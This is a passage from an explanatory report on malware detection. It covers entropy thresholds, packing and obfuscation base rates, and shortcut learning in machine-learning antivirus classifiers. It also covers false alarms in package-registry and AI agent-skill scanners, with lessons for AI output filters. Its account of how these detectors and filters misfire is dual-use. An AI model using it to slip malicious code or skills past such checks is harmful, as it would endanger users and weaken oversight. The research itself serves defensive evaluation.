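Whole files cause similar false alarms. *ViPER* (2026), a paper on recognising packed malware, summarises an earlier evaluation in which entropy thresholds produced too many false positives on compressed archives, self-extracting installers and media files. DShield's *Using File Entropy to Identify "Ransomwared" Files* adds Microsoft Office documents. These are also compressed, so entropy alone cannot distinguish a healthy document from one that ransomware has encrypted.

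### Where the threshold came from

*ViPER* credits Robert Lyda and James Hamrock (2007) with using entropy to detect packing. They took 100 programs from a Windows XP system folder, made packed copies with three packers and encrypted copies with another tool, and added a set of plain text files. Their program, Bintropy, split each file into 256-byte blocks, skipped blocks that were mostly zeros and calculated the entropy of the rest.

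| Files | Average entropy of the blocks | Highest block, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.347 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary programs | 5.099 | 6.227 |
| Packed programs | 6.801 | 7.233 |
| Encrypted programs | 7.175 | 7.303 |

Bintropy labelled a file as packed or encrypted if its average block entropy was above 6.677 and its highest block entropy was above 7.199. The encrypted files scored about 7.2, which is the most that random data can score in blocks of 256 bytes. A whole file can score up to 8, so the two kinds of score can't be compared directly. A cutoff of 7.0 for the block average would have missed a typical packed program in the experiment, which scored 6.801.

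Lyda and Hamrock wanted to help analysts who already had a large collection of malware and needed to know which samples to unpack first. A false alarm for them was a malware sample wrongly flagged as packed. Their measurements give no reason to treat a packed file of unknown origin as malicious.

Bintropy's developers calculated that it would wrongly flag only 0.038% of unpacked files and miss 0.005% of packed ones. Both figures are probably far too low, because they come from confidence intervals for the average of a group of files, and individual files vary much more than the average does. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026), Zhong, Qian and colleagues tested Bintropy and 16 other tools on files whose packing they had confirmed by unpacking them. On average, the tools recognised only 63.6% of packed files as packed. In one case, Bintropy reported no packing in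 a file packed with the commercial packer Themida, and five other tools misidentified the packer, giving three different names between them.

Developers have since chosen different thresholds, mostly from experience. Li, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*, report that the developers of one popular tool lowered its limit from 7.0 to 6.5 to catch more disguised samples, while two other tools use 7.4 to reduce false positives. They found no systematic, large-scale validation behind such choices. Checking each section of a program separately, rather than the whole file at once, can increase false positives by up to 818.2%, because a single compressed image or icon may be enough to trigger the alarm.

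Low entropy doesn't rule out packing either. Mantovani and colleagues examined 46,295 malware samples with entropy below 7.0 and found that 31.5% of them were packed.

Security companies knew early on about the risk to harmless software. Vuksan's *Hurricane approach*, from a 2007 industry conference, warned against relying too heavily on packer detection and gave examples of good applications that pack their files.

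### How common packing is

*Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, covers three million downloads by customers of the antivirus company Trend Micro between January and August 2014. Known packers were almost as common in the harmless files (54%) as in the malicious ones (58%). Of the 69 packers identified, 35 appeared in both groups.

The figure for harmless files is probably higher than it would be for all software. The list of packers includes Inno, a tool for building installers, and programs downloaded from the web often come as installers. The study also left out downloads from major vendors such as Microsoft and stopped recording a file once 20 computers had downloaded it. The researchers couldn't classify 83% of the files, so the comparison covers only the minority whose status they considered clear.

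Aghakhani and colleagues obtained data from a security company for 2015 to 2018, in which 75% of malicious samples and up to 50% of harmless ones were packed. They describe these shares as lower bounds because their tools may have missed some packed files.

A third count, in Vigna's *Unpacking Packed Malware* (2017), found a much larger difference, with packing in 37% of recent malware and 6% of harmless software. His team ran each program and watched whether it unpacked itself, so they were less likely to miss an unusual packer and would not count an installer just because its format appeared on a list. But a packed program may not unpack in a test environment, for example because it detects the monitoring.

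The share of harmless software that is packed ranges from 6% to 54% across these studies, varying far more than the share of malware. Different definitions of packing and different samples of software probably explain much of this variation. Detection errors may explain some of it, since the tools that Zhong and colleagues tested missed more than a third of packed files on average.

The labels can also distort the comparison. Rahbarinia and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least one of ten trusted engines flagged it. Several tests have shown that some engines flag harmless programs merely for being packed, and any such files in this study would have raised the share counted as malicious.

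All three counts use data from 2018 or earlier, and developers have since changed both their tools and their habits. *Beyond the Wrapper* still describes packing as substantially more common among the malicious samples in training data, but the collections researchers use may differ from the software on people's computers.

### Scripts on ordinary websites

Web scripts are closer to what an AI output filter reads, because they are source code. Skolka, Staicu and Pradel (2019), in *Anything to Hide?*, collected scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites and had 424,023 left after removing duplicates and very short or very long files. They trained one neural network to recognise transformed (minified or obfuscated) code and another to recognise obfuscation alone.

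The networks classified 38.5% of the scripts as transformed but only 0.67%, or 2,842 scripts, as obfuscated. Five experienced JavaScript developers judged a sample by hand and mostly agreed with the networks' classifications. The first network missed some transformed scripts, so the true share was probably somewhat higher than 38.5%.

About 87% of the obfuscated scripts resembled the output of one free online tool. The tool encodes the whole script as text and adds a command that decodes and runs it. This is closer to packing than to obfuscation under Mantovani and colleagues' definition, although web researchers usually call it obfuscation.

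Skolka and colleagues also ran the obfuscated scripts to see what they did. Some appeared to contain ordinary code, such as hash functions. Others read details that can identify a visitor's browser, and one checked the time 336,000 times, which the researchers considered a likely sign of an attack based on precise timing. Tracking visitors is common on commercial websites, but many visitors would object to it, so some of these scripts would be hard to label even if we knew exactly what they did.

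Moog, Demmel and colleagues (2021) later found much more minification. In *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, they examined 46,238 scripts from the 10,000 most popular websites in September 2020 and classified 68.20% as minified and 0.40% as obfuscated. Of the websites, 89.4% had at least one minified or obfuscated script. The share of minified scripts is higher partly because Moog and colleagues looked at more popular sites, which minify more, and accepted files of up to 2 MB. Skolka and colleagues had excluded files over 40 kB, which removes many minified libraries.

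Moog and colleagues also examined packages from npm, a large public collection of JavaScript code that programmers use in their own projects. Only 8.7% of those scripts were transformed. Programs that run on a server load such packages from the local disk, so developers have little reason to shrink them.

The researchers then ran the same classifier on three collections of malicious scripts from 2015 to 2017. It classified 28.93%, 65.94% and 73.07% of the scripts as transformed. In two of the three collections, this share was lower than for scripts on popular websites. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers checked by hand 100 malicious scripts that had been classified as regular and found disguised names in 57.

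These figures also need updating. *OBsmith* (2025), a paper on testing obfuscation tools, calls the work of Skolka and colleagues an early measurement and notes that JavaScript and its common obfuscation tools have changed considerably since.

### What the sign is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign points to malware. It is the share of malicious items that have the sign, divided by the share of harmless items that have it. The odds that an item is malicious after seeing the sign equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

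In the data of Rahbarinia and colleagues, the ratio for packing is 58/54, or about 1.07. If 10% of a group of files are malicious, the odds that a given file is malicious are 1 to 9. If the file is packed, the odds become 1.07 to 9, and the probability of malice rises from 10% to 10.7%. If it isn't packed, the probability falls to 9.2%. Knowing whether a file is packed therefore barely changes the estimate. The table shows the same calculation for the other measurements, each starting from 10%.

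| Measurement | Malicious with the sign | Harmless with the sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability of malice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known packer, 2014 (Rahbarinia and colleagues) | 58% | 54% | 1.07 | 10.7% |
| Packing, 2015–2018 (Aghakhani and colleagues) | 75% | 50% at most | 1.5 or more | 14% or more |
| Unpacking seen at run time, published 2017 (Vigna) | 37% | 6% | 6.2 | 41% |
| Transformed script, compared with popular websites (Moog and colleagues) | 29–73% | 68.6% | 0.4–1.07 | 4–11% |
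| Transformed script, compared with npm packages (Moog and colleagues) | 29–73% | 8.7% | 3.3–8.4 | 27–48% |

The last two rows use the same malicious scripts and differ only in their harmless code. A transformed script on a popular website is weak evidence of malice, or even slight evidence against it, but one in an npm package deserves a closer look. No single ratio will therefore suit an AI filter that handles both. The ratios for websites may also be a little too low, because Moog and colleagues compared older malware with websites from 2020, by which time minification had become more common on popular sites.

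Specific techniques are better indicators of malware than transformation in general. When Moog and colleagues looked only at transformed scripts, their classifier put the average probability of disguised text strings at 17% to 21% in the malicious collections and less than 3.3% in harmless code. That suggests a malicious-to-harmless ratio of at least 5, although the figures are averages of the classifier's confidence, not counts of scripts.

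Rennhard, a computer scientist in Zurich, and his co-authors argue that few harmless scripts are obfuscated, so a reliable obfuscation detector would be valuable against attacks. The website studies support the claim that few harmless scripts are obfuscated. If half of malicious scripts (an invented figure) and 0.40% of harmless ones were obfuscated, the likelihood ratio would be 125, far higher than any in the table.

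The difficulty is distinguishing obfuscation from minification, which was about 170 times as common on the websites that Moog and colleagues studied. If the detector misclassified 1 in 100 minified scripts as obfuscated, it would flag about 1.1% of harmless scripts instead of 0.40%. The ratio would fall from 125 to about 46, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged harmless scripts would be only minified.

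## What antivirus classifiers learn from packed programs

A scanner can learn to treat packing as a sign of malware without anyone writing that rule. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 malicious programs, all packed, and 1,000 harmless ones, none packed. The rule "packed means malicious" classifies all 2,000 correctly. Once the classifier has learned this rule, nothing in training pushes it towards a harder one about what the programs do. It also gets a perfect score when tested on more files from the same collection. The mistake appears only when someone scans a harmless packed program.

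In this case, the classifier uses packing as a shortcut for identifying malware. A classifier can also learn shortcuts for identifying harmless programs. If every harmless program in the training data had a digital signature, an unsigned hobby project would look suspicious even if its code were harmless.

### Packed Windows files on VirusTotal

In 2013 Lakshman Nataraj and others at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested how antivirus engines react to packed goodware. They submitted program files from several versions of Windows to VirusTotal, and Vigna, who helped run the test, reports that every engine passed them. The team then packed the files with four packers and submitted them again. A packed file counted as a false positive if at least ten engines flagged it. Balzarotti and Vigna (2018), in *When Malware Is Packing Heat*, give the results:

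| Packer | False positives |
|---|---|
| UPX | 0% |
| BEP | 72.78% |
| NsPack | 98.72% |
| Upack | 99.88% |

Accounts of the test differ on how many files it used. Aghakhani and colleagues write that Nataraj packed 16,663 system files, but Balzarotti and Vigna list 7,983 original files and 16,663 packed ones. Vigna separately recalls almost 8,000 originals and about 16,000 packed files, so the larger number is almost certainly the count after packing. Running four packers on each original could have produced nearly 32,000 files, but the team discarded packed files that no longer seemed to work.

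Packing doesn't change what a program does, so the engines must have reacted to the packers. They must have reacted only to particular packers, because the UPX files didn't set off alarms. Balzarotti and Vigna blame machine learning, which they think learns the wrong thing when most malware is packed.

Deliberately written rules could have produced much the same pattern. *Exepacker blacklisting* (Szappanos, 2007) explains why the Hungarian antivirus company VirusBuster began blocking certain packers in December 2006. The company blocked packers that only malware authors had and allowed those common in legitimate products, including UPX and Themida. Other packers, such as Upack and NsPack, were available to anyone but appeared mostly in malware. VirusBuster decided which of these to block by how common they were, and accepted that it would flag some legitimate programs. Several competitors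 also blocked packers. VirusTotal shows only verdicts, so Nataraj's test can't distinguish a learned shortcut from a deliberate rule.

VirusBuster had practical reasons for its policy. Of the new samples it detected, 14.2% set off an alarm only because of their packer. In the first quarter of 2007 the policy caught 20,000 samples, and fewer than a dozen users complained about false alarms. The true number of mistakes was surely higher, since many people who lose a program this way never write to the vendor. Szappanos doubted that "false positive" was the right term, because the scanner correctly identified the packer a file used, but he acknowledged that this would not console users whose favourite programs had been quarantined.

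He objected in advance to tests like Nataraj's, arguing that anyone can create thousands of false alarms by packing harmless files with a packer that legitimate developers rarely use, but that real users would never encounter those files. The objection is fair for the 99.88% figure for Upack, which measures how the engines reacted to Upack, not how often customers saw a false alarm.

The objection is weaker for Themida, which software companies do use to protect their products. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 program files from a fresh Windows 10 installation with Themida and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten engines flagged each of 564 files, or 92% of the total. In 2017, Vigna's team packed ten harmless programs with Obsidium, another commercial packer. On average, a quarter of the 64 engines flagged each one. Ten programs are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result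 fits the larger tests.

### Higher accuracy, more false alarms

To test whether training alone can produce this error, Balzarotti and Vigna repeatedly trained a classifier on 5,173 malicious programs and 5,173 unpacked harmless ones. They changed only the share of the malware that was packed, then measured how often the classifier flagged packed harmless programs as malicious.

| Share of training malware that was packed | Accuracy | False positives on packed goodware |
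|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 35.4% |
| 95% | 96.1% | 49.7% |
| 100% | 96.8% | 52.5% |

With only 258 packed malware samples among the 5,173, false positives on packed goodware nearly tripled. The last version flagged more than half of all packed goodware, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. Accuracy was presumably measured on files like those in training, which included no packed goodware.

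### What Aghakhani and colleagues tested

Aghakhani and colleagues (2020) carried out the most thorough study of this problem. They began with 50,724 Windows programs that people had encountered in practice: 4,396 unpacked harmless ones, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They kept a program only if their sources agreed on whether it was malicious. They then packed these programs with nine well-known packers and one of their own, which added 341,444 files for a total of 392,168.

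From each file they extracted about 56,500 features in nine families, all of which a scanner can read without running the program.

| Family | Number of features | What the features record |
|---|---|---|
| File headers | 28 | General properties, such as the amount of data the program starts with |
| Sections | 570 | The size, entropy and settings of each part of the file |
| Imported libraries | 4,305 | Which shared collections of code the program uses |
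| Imported functions | 19,168 | Which functions it takes from those libraries |
| Rich Header | 66 | Traces of the tools that built the program |
| Byte sequences | 13,000 | Whether the file contains particular runs of six bytes |
| Instruction sequences | 2,500 | How prominent certain runs of up to four machine instructions are |
| Text strings | 16,900 | Whether the file contains particular pieces of readable text |
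| Whole file | 2 | Its size and entropy |

The published results are for a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether the entropy of a section exceeds some value. Neural networks and other methods gave similar results.

The classifier was first trained on unpacked goodware and packed malware. It wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked goodware but 23.40% of packed goodware, almost nine times the rate. All the programs in this test came from the original collection, so Szappanos's objection to artificial samples doesn't apply.

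A classifier trained to recognise particular packers identified, with precision and recall above 99.99%, which of the nine packers had produced a file. Packers leave such obvious traces that a classifier will probably use those traces whenever they help to predict the labels.

The researchers next trained a classifier on data in which the packer perfectly predicted the label: goodware packed with four "good" packers and malware packed with the five "bad" ones. They then tested it on the reverse, goodware from the bad packers and malware from the good ones, and repeated this for every way of dividing the packers. Accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, whereas guessing would have scored about 50%. Scores near zero mean the classifier had learned to label files by their packer, which gave the wrong answer almost every time.

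### Some useful information survives packing

Aghakhani and colleagues found that such classifiers can learn to detect more than packing. When they trained a classifier on packed malware from the nine packers and only unpacked goodware, it flagged 99.76% of packed goodware. As they replaced the unpacked goodware in the training set with packed goodware, that figure fell to 16.03%. By the end, every training file was packed, so the classifier could not use packing to tell malware from goodware, yet it missed only 11.16% of the malware.

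They also trained and tested a separate classifier for each packer. All the files given to a classifier had the same packer, so neither packing nor the choice of packer could reveal which files were malicious. False-positive rates were between 3.5% and 9.9%, and the classifiers missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of malware. Packed files must therefore contain some information that helps distinguish malware from goodware.

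The information left in packed files varied by packer. Themida keeps the Rich Header, a record of the tools used to build the program, and a classifier that used only this header reached 89.03% accuracy on Themida files. UPX keeps one imported function from each library the original program used, and a classifier that used only imported functions reached 89.11% accuracy on UPX files. Packers also tend to leave the beginnings of embedded resources unencrypted, including the headers of .CAB files, a Microsoft archive format. In the original collection, about 39% of harmless programs had such headers, compared with 4% of malicious ones.

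None of these features describes what a program does. An embedded archive doesn't make a program safe, and malware can be built with the same tools as a text editor. The amount of data a program starts with was the most important header feature for eight of the nine packers. For five of those eight, including Themida, malware tended to have more of this data than goodware, while for the other three it tended to have less. A classifier that learned the pattern from one packer could therefore misclassify a file packed with another.

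Training on more packed goodware also produced more false positives on unpacked goodware. The researchers kept the training set the same size, so each packed program replaced an unpacked one. In the original collection, false positives on unpacked goodware rose from 3.18% to 16.24% when all the training goodware was packed, so a classifier needs to train on both kinds. Even a version trained on a careful mixture wrongly flagged 9.70% of harmless test files, far too many for a scanner that checks every program on a computer.

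### Packers missing from the training data

New packers keep appearing, and malware authors often write their own. Aghakhani and colleagues simulated this by excluding one packer's files from training, then testing the classifier on harmless and malicious files packed with it.

| Packer left out | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 5.16% | 4.47% |
| MPRESS | 5.43% | 4.53% |
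| Themida | 6.21% | 3.29% |
| PELock | 7.30% | 3.74% |
| UPX | 11.21% | 4.34% |
| Obsidium | 17.42% | 3.32% |
| tElock | 43.65% | 2.02% |
| PECompact | 47.49% | 2.14% |
| kkrunchy | 83.06% | 2.50% |

The classifier still caught malware packed with unfamiliar packers, but for three of those packers it also flagged a large share of harmless files. It flagged them because they lacked the usual signs of harmlessness, not because they contained anything typical of malware. The classifier had learned to treat .CAB headers as evidence that a file was harmless, but only 181 of the 5,235 harmless tElock files had one, and relatively few PECompact files did. For kkrunchy, the missing evidence was version information, which most packers keep and kkrunchy removes.

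The imbalance between the two error rates reversed when the researchers trained the classifier on files they had packed themselves and tested it on packed programs from the original collection. It flagged 7.27% of harmless programs but missed 41.84% of malicious ones.

Using more features did not always help. The researchers trained a classifier on the original collection using all the features, and it flagged 74.85% of harmless files that they later packed with Petite. When they gave it only the 66 Rich Header features, that figure fell to 8.44%. With all the features, the classifier had relied on some that worked better on the training files but stopped working on Petite files. However, the Rich Header classifier flagged nearly every harmless file when the packer was one that usually removes the header.

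In another experiment, the researchers used their own packer, which encrypts the whole program with AES. Their classifier still reached 72.67% accuracy, mainly by using file size and entropy, because the harmless programs in the collection happened to be larger. When the researchers removed those two features and chose the others from a balanced set of encrypted files, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

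A classifier could label every such file malicious or every one harmless, or the scanner could run the program before deciding. Aghakhani and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier must label them all malicious therefore doesn't follow. If a scanner must decide from the file alone, its developer has to choose between blocking legitimate companies' encrypted products and letting malware through.

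### Commercial scanners

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files from each packer to VirusTotal. They looked at six engines that, according to their makers, use machine learning to classify programs without running them. These engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files, depending on the engine and packer.

Each engine flagged harmless and malicious files from the same packer at rates within two percentage points of each other. Whether a program was harmful therefore had very little to do with which packed files an engine flagged. The researchers concluded that the engines detect packing instead of malice, but the figures don't quite fit that description. An engine that flagged every packed file would miss no packed malware, and these engines missed between 9% and 34% of it.

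Vigna cautions that engines on VirusTotal don't run in their most effective configuration. A customer's installed product may have other defences, such as watching what a program does or checking it against a list of known safe files, so these error rates may not match what customers see.

### The 2024 study of packer bias

Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection*, repeated several of these experiments with files from 2019 and 2020. They used eight packers and similar tools, only three of which Aghakhani and colleagues had tested. They compared five detectors. One used features much like those in the nine families, one read a file's raw bytes, and three converted the file into a greyscale picture and applied image recognition.

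The main findings held up. All five detectors could identify the packing tool in more than 99% of test files. After training with four tools used only for goodware and four only for malware, the feature-based detector passed nearly all harmless files from the "good" tools. It passed fewer than 1% of those from three of the "bad" tools and 59% of those from the fourth, which alters files without packing them. A detector's design affects how strongly it relies on this shortcut, as one of the image-based detectors was less biased and still passed 71% of the harmless files from one "bad" packing tool.

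When Gibert and colleagues added only packed malware to the training data, the detectors flagged more packed harmless programs. Adding only packed harmless programs instead made the detectors miss more packed malware. So a developer who responds to complaints by adding thousands of packed harmless programs and no packed malware may teach the detector to treat packing as a sign that a program is safe.

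Training on equal numbers of packed and unpacked programs in each class reduced false alarms for some packers but not all. The feature-based detector passed 73% of UPX-packed goodware when trained without packed files and 88% after balanced training. For Themida, the share rose from 81% to 88%. But the detector still flagged 98% of the goodware encrypted with one tool, which was probably rare or absent in the training data.

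The researchers then added 4,000 harmless and 4,000 malicious files from that tool to the training data. The feature-based detector classified nearly all of the tool's files as harmless, including the malicious ones. The detector that read raw bytes flagged nearly all of the malicious files, but also 59% of the harmless ones. The two detectors had the same training data and little to distinguish the files by, yet they erred in opposite directions, which confirms that a classifier won't necessarily label an unreadable file malicious.

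Commercial engines again did badly on some packers. Gibert and colleagues tested eight engines on VirusTotal, and these flagged between 41% and almost 100% of Themida-packed goodware. Six of the engines could process UPX-packed goodware, and five of those flagged 11% or less of it, though the sixth flagged 49%. The engines in the 2019 test had flagged 67% to 86% of UPX-packed goodware. The two studies used different programs, and perhaps different engines, so it is hard to tell whether scanners have improved. The high false-positive rates for Themida are better established, because both studies found them.

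### Learning to recognise Microsoft

Antivirus training data contains other shortcuts besides packing. Researchers need many programs they know are harmless, and a clean installation of Windows is an easy source. Malware comes from public collections. Nearly all the harmless programs then come from one company, Microsoft.

Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, assembled such a training set, with 175,875 malicious files and 269,431 harmless ones. All but 1,195 of the harmless files came from Windows. The classifier used short runs of bytes, called byte n-grams, as its features. For example, the six bytes that spell "Micros" could help it separate Microsoft's files from the rest, although they don't indicate what a program does.

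The classifier scored well in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a collection and tests on the rest, but did poorly on new data. The researchers obtained a second collection from an antivirus company, with 200,000 malicious and 200,000 harmless training files meant to represent what people have on their computers, apart from Microsoft's own programs. A classifier trained on this collection reached 87% accuracy on the Windows-based collection, with harmless and malicious files weighted equally.

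In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) describe the problem as classifiers learning to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". Classifiers trained on the antivirus company's collection also worked on the Windows-based one, but not the reverse. This makes sense because a classifier that has seen harmless programs from many developers can't rely on traces of only one. A classifier that has learned to recognise Microsoft's software is likely to raise false alarms on programs written by independent developers.

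Many earlier results may have the same flaw. Zak, Raff and Nicholas note in *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?* that most studies took their harmless files from Windows, and they suspect that this explains some of the good results. They also tested a suspicion from the 2016 study that byte sequences capture little except readable text and file headers. They found that a classifier can learn from the part of a file that holds the program's instructions, but what it learned there overlapped heavily with what it could learn from headers and imported functions. As with packing, the classifier did learn something from the program's contents, but probably much less than its accuracy suggested.

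Malware detectors still use byte sequences. Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Zipf-Gramming*, report that no other method they tried was small and fast enough for many of their malware-detection products. They present a faster way to select useful sequences from terabytes of programs, which let them train on much more data. A standard measure of how well the classifier ranks new malware above goodware improved by up to 30%. More data can weaken a shortcut, but only if it comes from more varied sources, and another million files from Windows would strengthen the association with Microsoft.

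### Tests that expose a shortcut

Developers usually set aside a random part of their collection for testing. If 90% of the malware in the collection is packed and 5% of the goodware is, the test set will have about the same percentages, so a classifier that relies on packing will do as well in the test as it did in training. Setting aside more files doesn't help, because they have the same bias.

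A hold-out test excludes a whole group of files from training, chosen according to the suspected shortcut. To hold out a packer, for example, the developer trains the classifier without any files from that packer, harmless or malicious, and then tests it on those files. If false positives jump from 5% to 83%, the classifier depended on something that the held-out packer changes.

| Bias in the collection | What the classifier may learn | What to hold out |
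|---|---|---|
| Malware and goodware come from different packers | Which packer produced the file | All files from one packer |
| Goodware comes from one company | Which company made the program | All files from one source, replaced in the test by another source |
| Malware is newer than goodware | How old the build tools are | All files after a certain date |
| Many malware samples are close relatives | What those relatives share | One whole family of malware |

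Raff and colleagues tested their first classifier on files from Windows 8, which they had kept out of training so that the same version would not appear in both sets. This prevented some overlap, but it couldn't show whether the classifier was treating Microsoft files as harmless, because Windows 8 also comes from Microsoft. To check for that, they needed harmless programs from other companies.

A test by date imitates the conditions a scanner works under after release. Developers update their compilers and libraries, and malware authors deliberately change their methods, so a feature that worked last year may stop working. Aghakhani and colleagues left this test for later work, so their error rates don't include the effect of age. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) propose dividing files by malware family, because a good detector should recognise malware from families it has never seen. This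 mainly reveals missed attacks, so a developer also has to hold out groups of harmless programs to find false alarms.

Testing a classifier on one held-out packer isn't enough to show that it can handle new ones. If Aghakhani and colleagues had held out only Petite, they would have found a false-positive rate of about 5% and might have concluded that their classifier could. They found the failures with tElock, PECompact and kkrunchy because they tested all nine packers. A hold-out test also doesn't measure how often ordinary users will see a false alarm, because that depends on how many harmless programs use each packer, and few use kkrunchy.

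The same tests would suit an AI output filter. If a developer collects harmful examples from hacking forums and harmless ones from beginners' programming exercises, the filter might learn to recognise network code by experienced programmers instead of harmful code. Testing the filter on harmless code from a company's network team would reveal this error, but testing it on a random sample of the collected examples would not.

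### When one shortcut replaces another

When a test exposes a shortcut, the obvious repair is to balance the training data. *Beyond the Wrapper* examines what a classifier learns after that repair. The study reused the original programs of Aghakhani and colleagues to train new classifiers on six mixtures. Each mixture contained 4,396 packed malicious programs and the same number of harmless ones. Across the six, the share of harmless programs that were packed rose in steps from none to all. The study then built a simple decision tree to imitate each classifier and used it to see which features mattered most.

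When the training data included no packed harmless programs, the classifier's most important feature was usually a four-byte sequence typical of programs built with Microsoft's compiler. In one run, the sequence occurred in 69% of the unpacked harmless programs and 8% of the packed malicious ones. Packing removes the sequence, so the classifier was in effect still detecting packing, by the sequence's absence.

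After the researchers added packed harmless programs, this sequence lost its importance, and byte sequences from digital signatures replaced it as important features. When 60% of the harmless programs were unpacked and 40% were packed, one such sequence occurred in 61% of the unpacked harmless programs, 67% of the packed harmless ones and 4% of the malware. Signatures remained important even when every program in the training set was packed. A different kind of classifier relied on much the same features.

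The researchers estimate that 85% to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. That estimate depends on their own judgement of each feature and on a simplified copy of the classifier. The main experiments also reuse programs from 2017, so they can't show whether newer collections have the same bias. Results were similar in a smaller test on another public dataset, where in most runs a single feature, such as a measure of byte entropy or one imported function, accounted for nearly all of the simplified tree's decisions.

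Some features of this kind are useful. A valid signature is reasonable evidence of who published a program, so a scanner may sensibly give it some weight. But many honest programmers don't sign their work, and a classifier that relies on signatures will rate their programs as more suspicious than a large company's. Such shortcuts can cause missed attacks as well as false alarms, because malware authors can exploit them.

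Balancing the number of packed programs between the harmless and malicious groups is therefore only a first step. In *ViPER*'s dataset of 200,000 files, 73% of harmless programs and 76% of malicious ones were packed, so packing alone would barely help a classifier tell them apart. The classifier could still learn which packers, signatures or build tools are more common in each group. To prevent that, a developer would have to balance those traits as well, or add evidence of what the programs do when they run, as Aghakhani and colleagues recommend.

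## Detecting malice in source code and agent behaviour

An AI output filter checks source code, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and tool calls, and rarely has to judge packed files. It can therefore determine what nearly every line does, but harmless programs and malware share many lines.

### Four kinds of signal in one script

Suppose a project's installation script contains these three lines of Python:

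```python
data = requests.get(INSTALLER_URL).content
open("setup.exe", "wb").write(data)
subprocess.run(["setup.exe"])
```

The script downloads a file, saves it and runs it. `INSTALLER_URL` points to a newer version of Python on the official Python website, so the script is harmless. A detector can use four kinds of signal to judge the script.

Surface signals are individual words and strings, such as a function's name or a random-looking piece of text. Structure is which function calls which, and in what order. Data flow is the path a piece of data takes through the program, for example from a password file to a web request. Context is whatever explains why the code exists, such as the project's documentation or the user's request.

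| Signal | What a detector finds in the script | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | A web request, an `.exe` file name and a command that starts a program | Suspicious |
| Structure | Download, save and run, in that order, as in malware that fetches other malware | Suspicious |
| Data flow | Outside data reaches a command that runs it, but no password or private file leaves the computer | Not theft, otherwise undecided |
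| Context | The documentation says the project needs this version of Python, and the address belongs to its publisher | Harmless |

As with an updater, changing only the download address could turn this script into malware without altering its structure or data flow. A detector would have to identify that the new address doesn't belong to Python's publisher, and an attacker can make that harder by writing documentation that explains the download.

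### Keyword scanners and package registries

Much of the evidence on surface signals comes from scanners for package registries, the public collections from which programmers install other people's code. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python. The harmless one fetches an image from a server on the same computer and converts it to base64 text. The malicious one reads the computer's list of user accounts, converts it to base64 and sends it to an outside address. Both use similar functions to encode data and build web requests, and three scanners flagged the harmless package. Tracing the data flow would distinguish the two, because one brings in an image and the other sends out account details.

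Scanners for agent skills make similar mistakes. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that gives an AI agent a new ability. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a pattern-matching scanner that reported code injection whenever it found Python's `re.compile()`. That function only prepares a text search, but the scanner's rule matched any call named `compile`. The scanner also reported leaked passwords when documentation showed a sample command or tests contained a made-up key. The researchers estimated that at most 1.1% of its alarms were correct, although undiscovered malware among the flagged skills would raise that figure.

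*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several scanners on 60 harmless and 80 malicious skills.

| Scanner | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious skills caught |
|---|---|---|
| YARA (matches files against written rules) | 49 of 60 | 73 of 80 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 33 of 60 | 73 of 80 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 40 of 60 | 68 of 80 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 17 of 60 | 26 of 80 |

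OSS-Detect-Backdoor produced an average of 11.7 alerts per harmless skill and 6.3 per malicious one, so counting its alerts would not have helped. The language model did not reduce Cisco's false alarms, but it had only 8 billion parameters. The study also used different rules to turn the two Cisco reports into verdicts, so the model may not have caused the increase from 33 to 40.

Registry administrators want far lower false-positive rates than existing scanners achieve. *Bad Snakes*, a 2023 study by Vu, Newman and Meyers, found in interviews that people who run PyPI considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate unacceptably high. Guo and colleagues put the rates of existing PyPI scanners at 15% to 30%.

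Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, collected 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days, or about 2,485 a day. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% means one false alarm every four days, and 15% means more than 370 a day. PyPI tried a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms.

Montaruli and colleagues tuned their detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, at which it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms. They consider this a few minutes' work for administrators, although the administrators in the earlier study had rejected a rate one-tenth as high. For a company that used 1,596 packages, they tuned the detector to 10%, and it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day. A tolerable rate therefore depends on how much material the scanner checks and who handles the alarms. In an AI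 coding service, a false alarm can interrupt a user immediately, whereas a registry can send it to an administrator for review.

### Language models as malware judges

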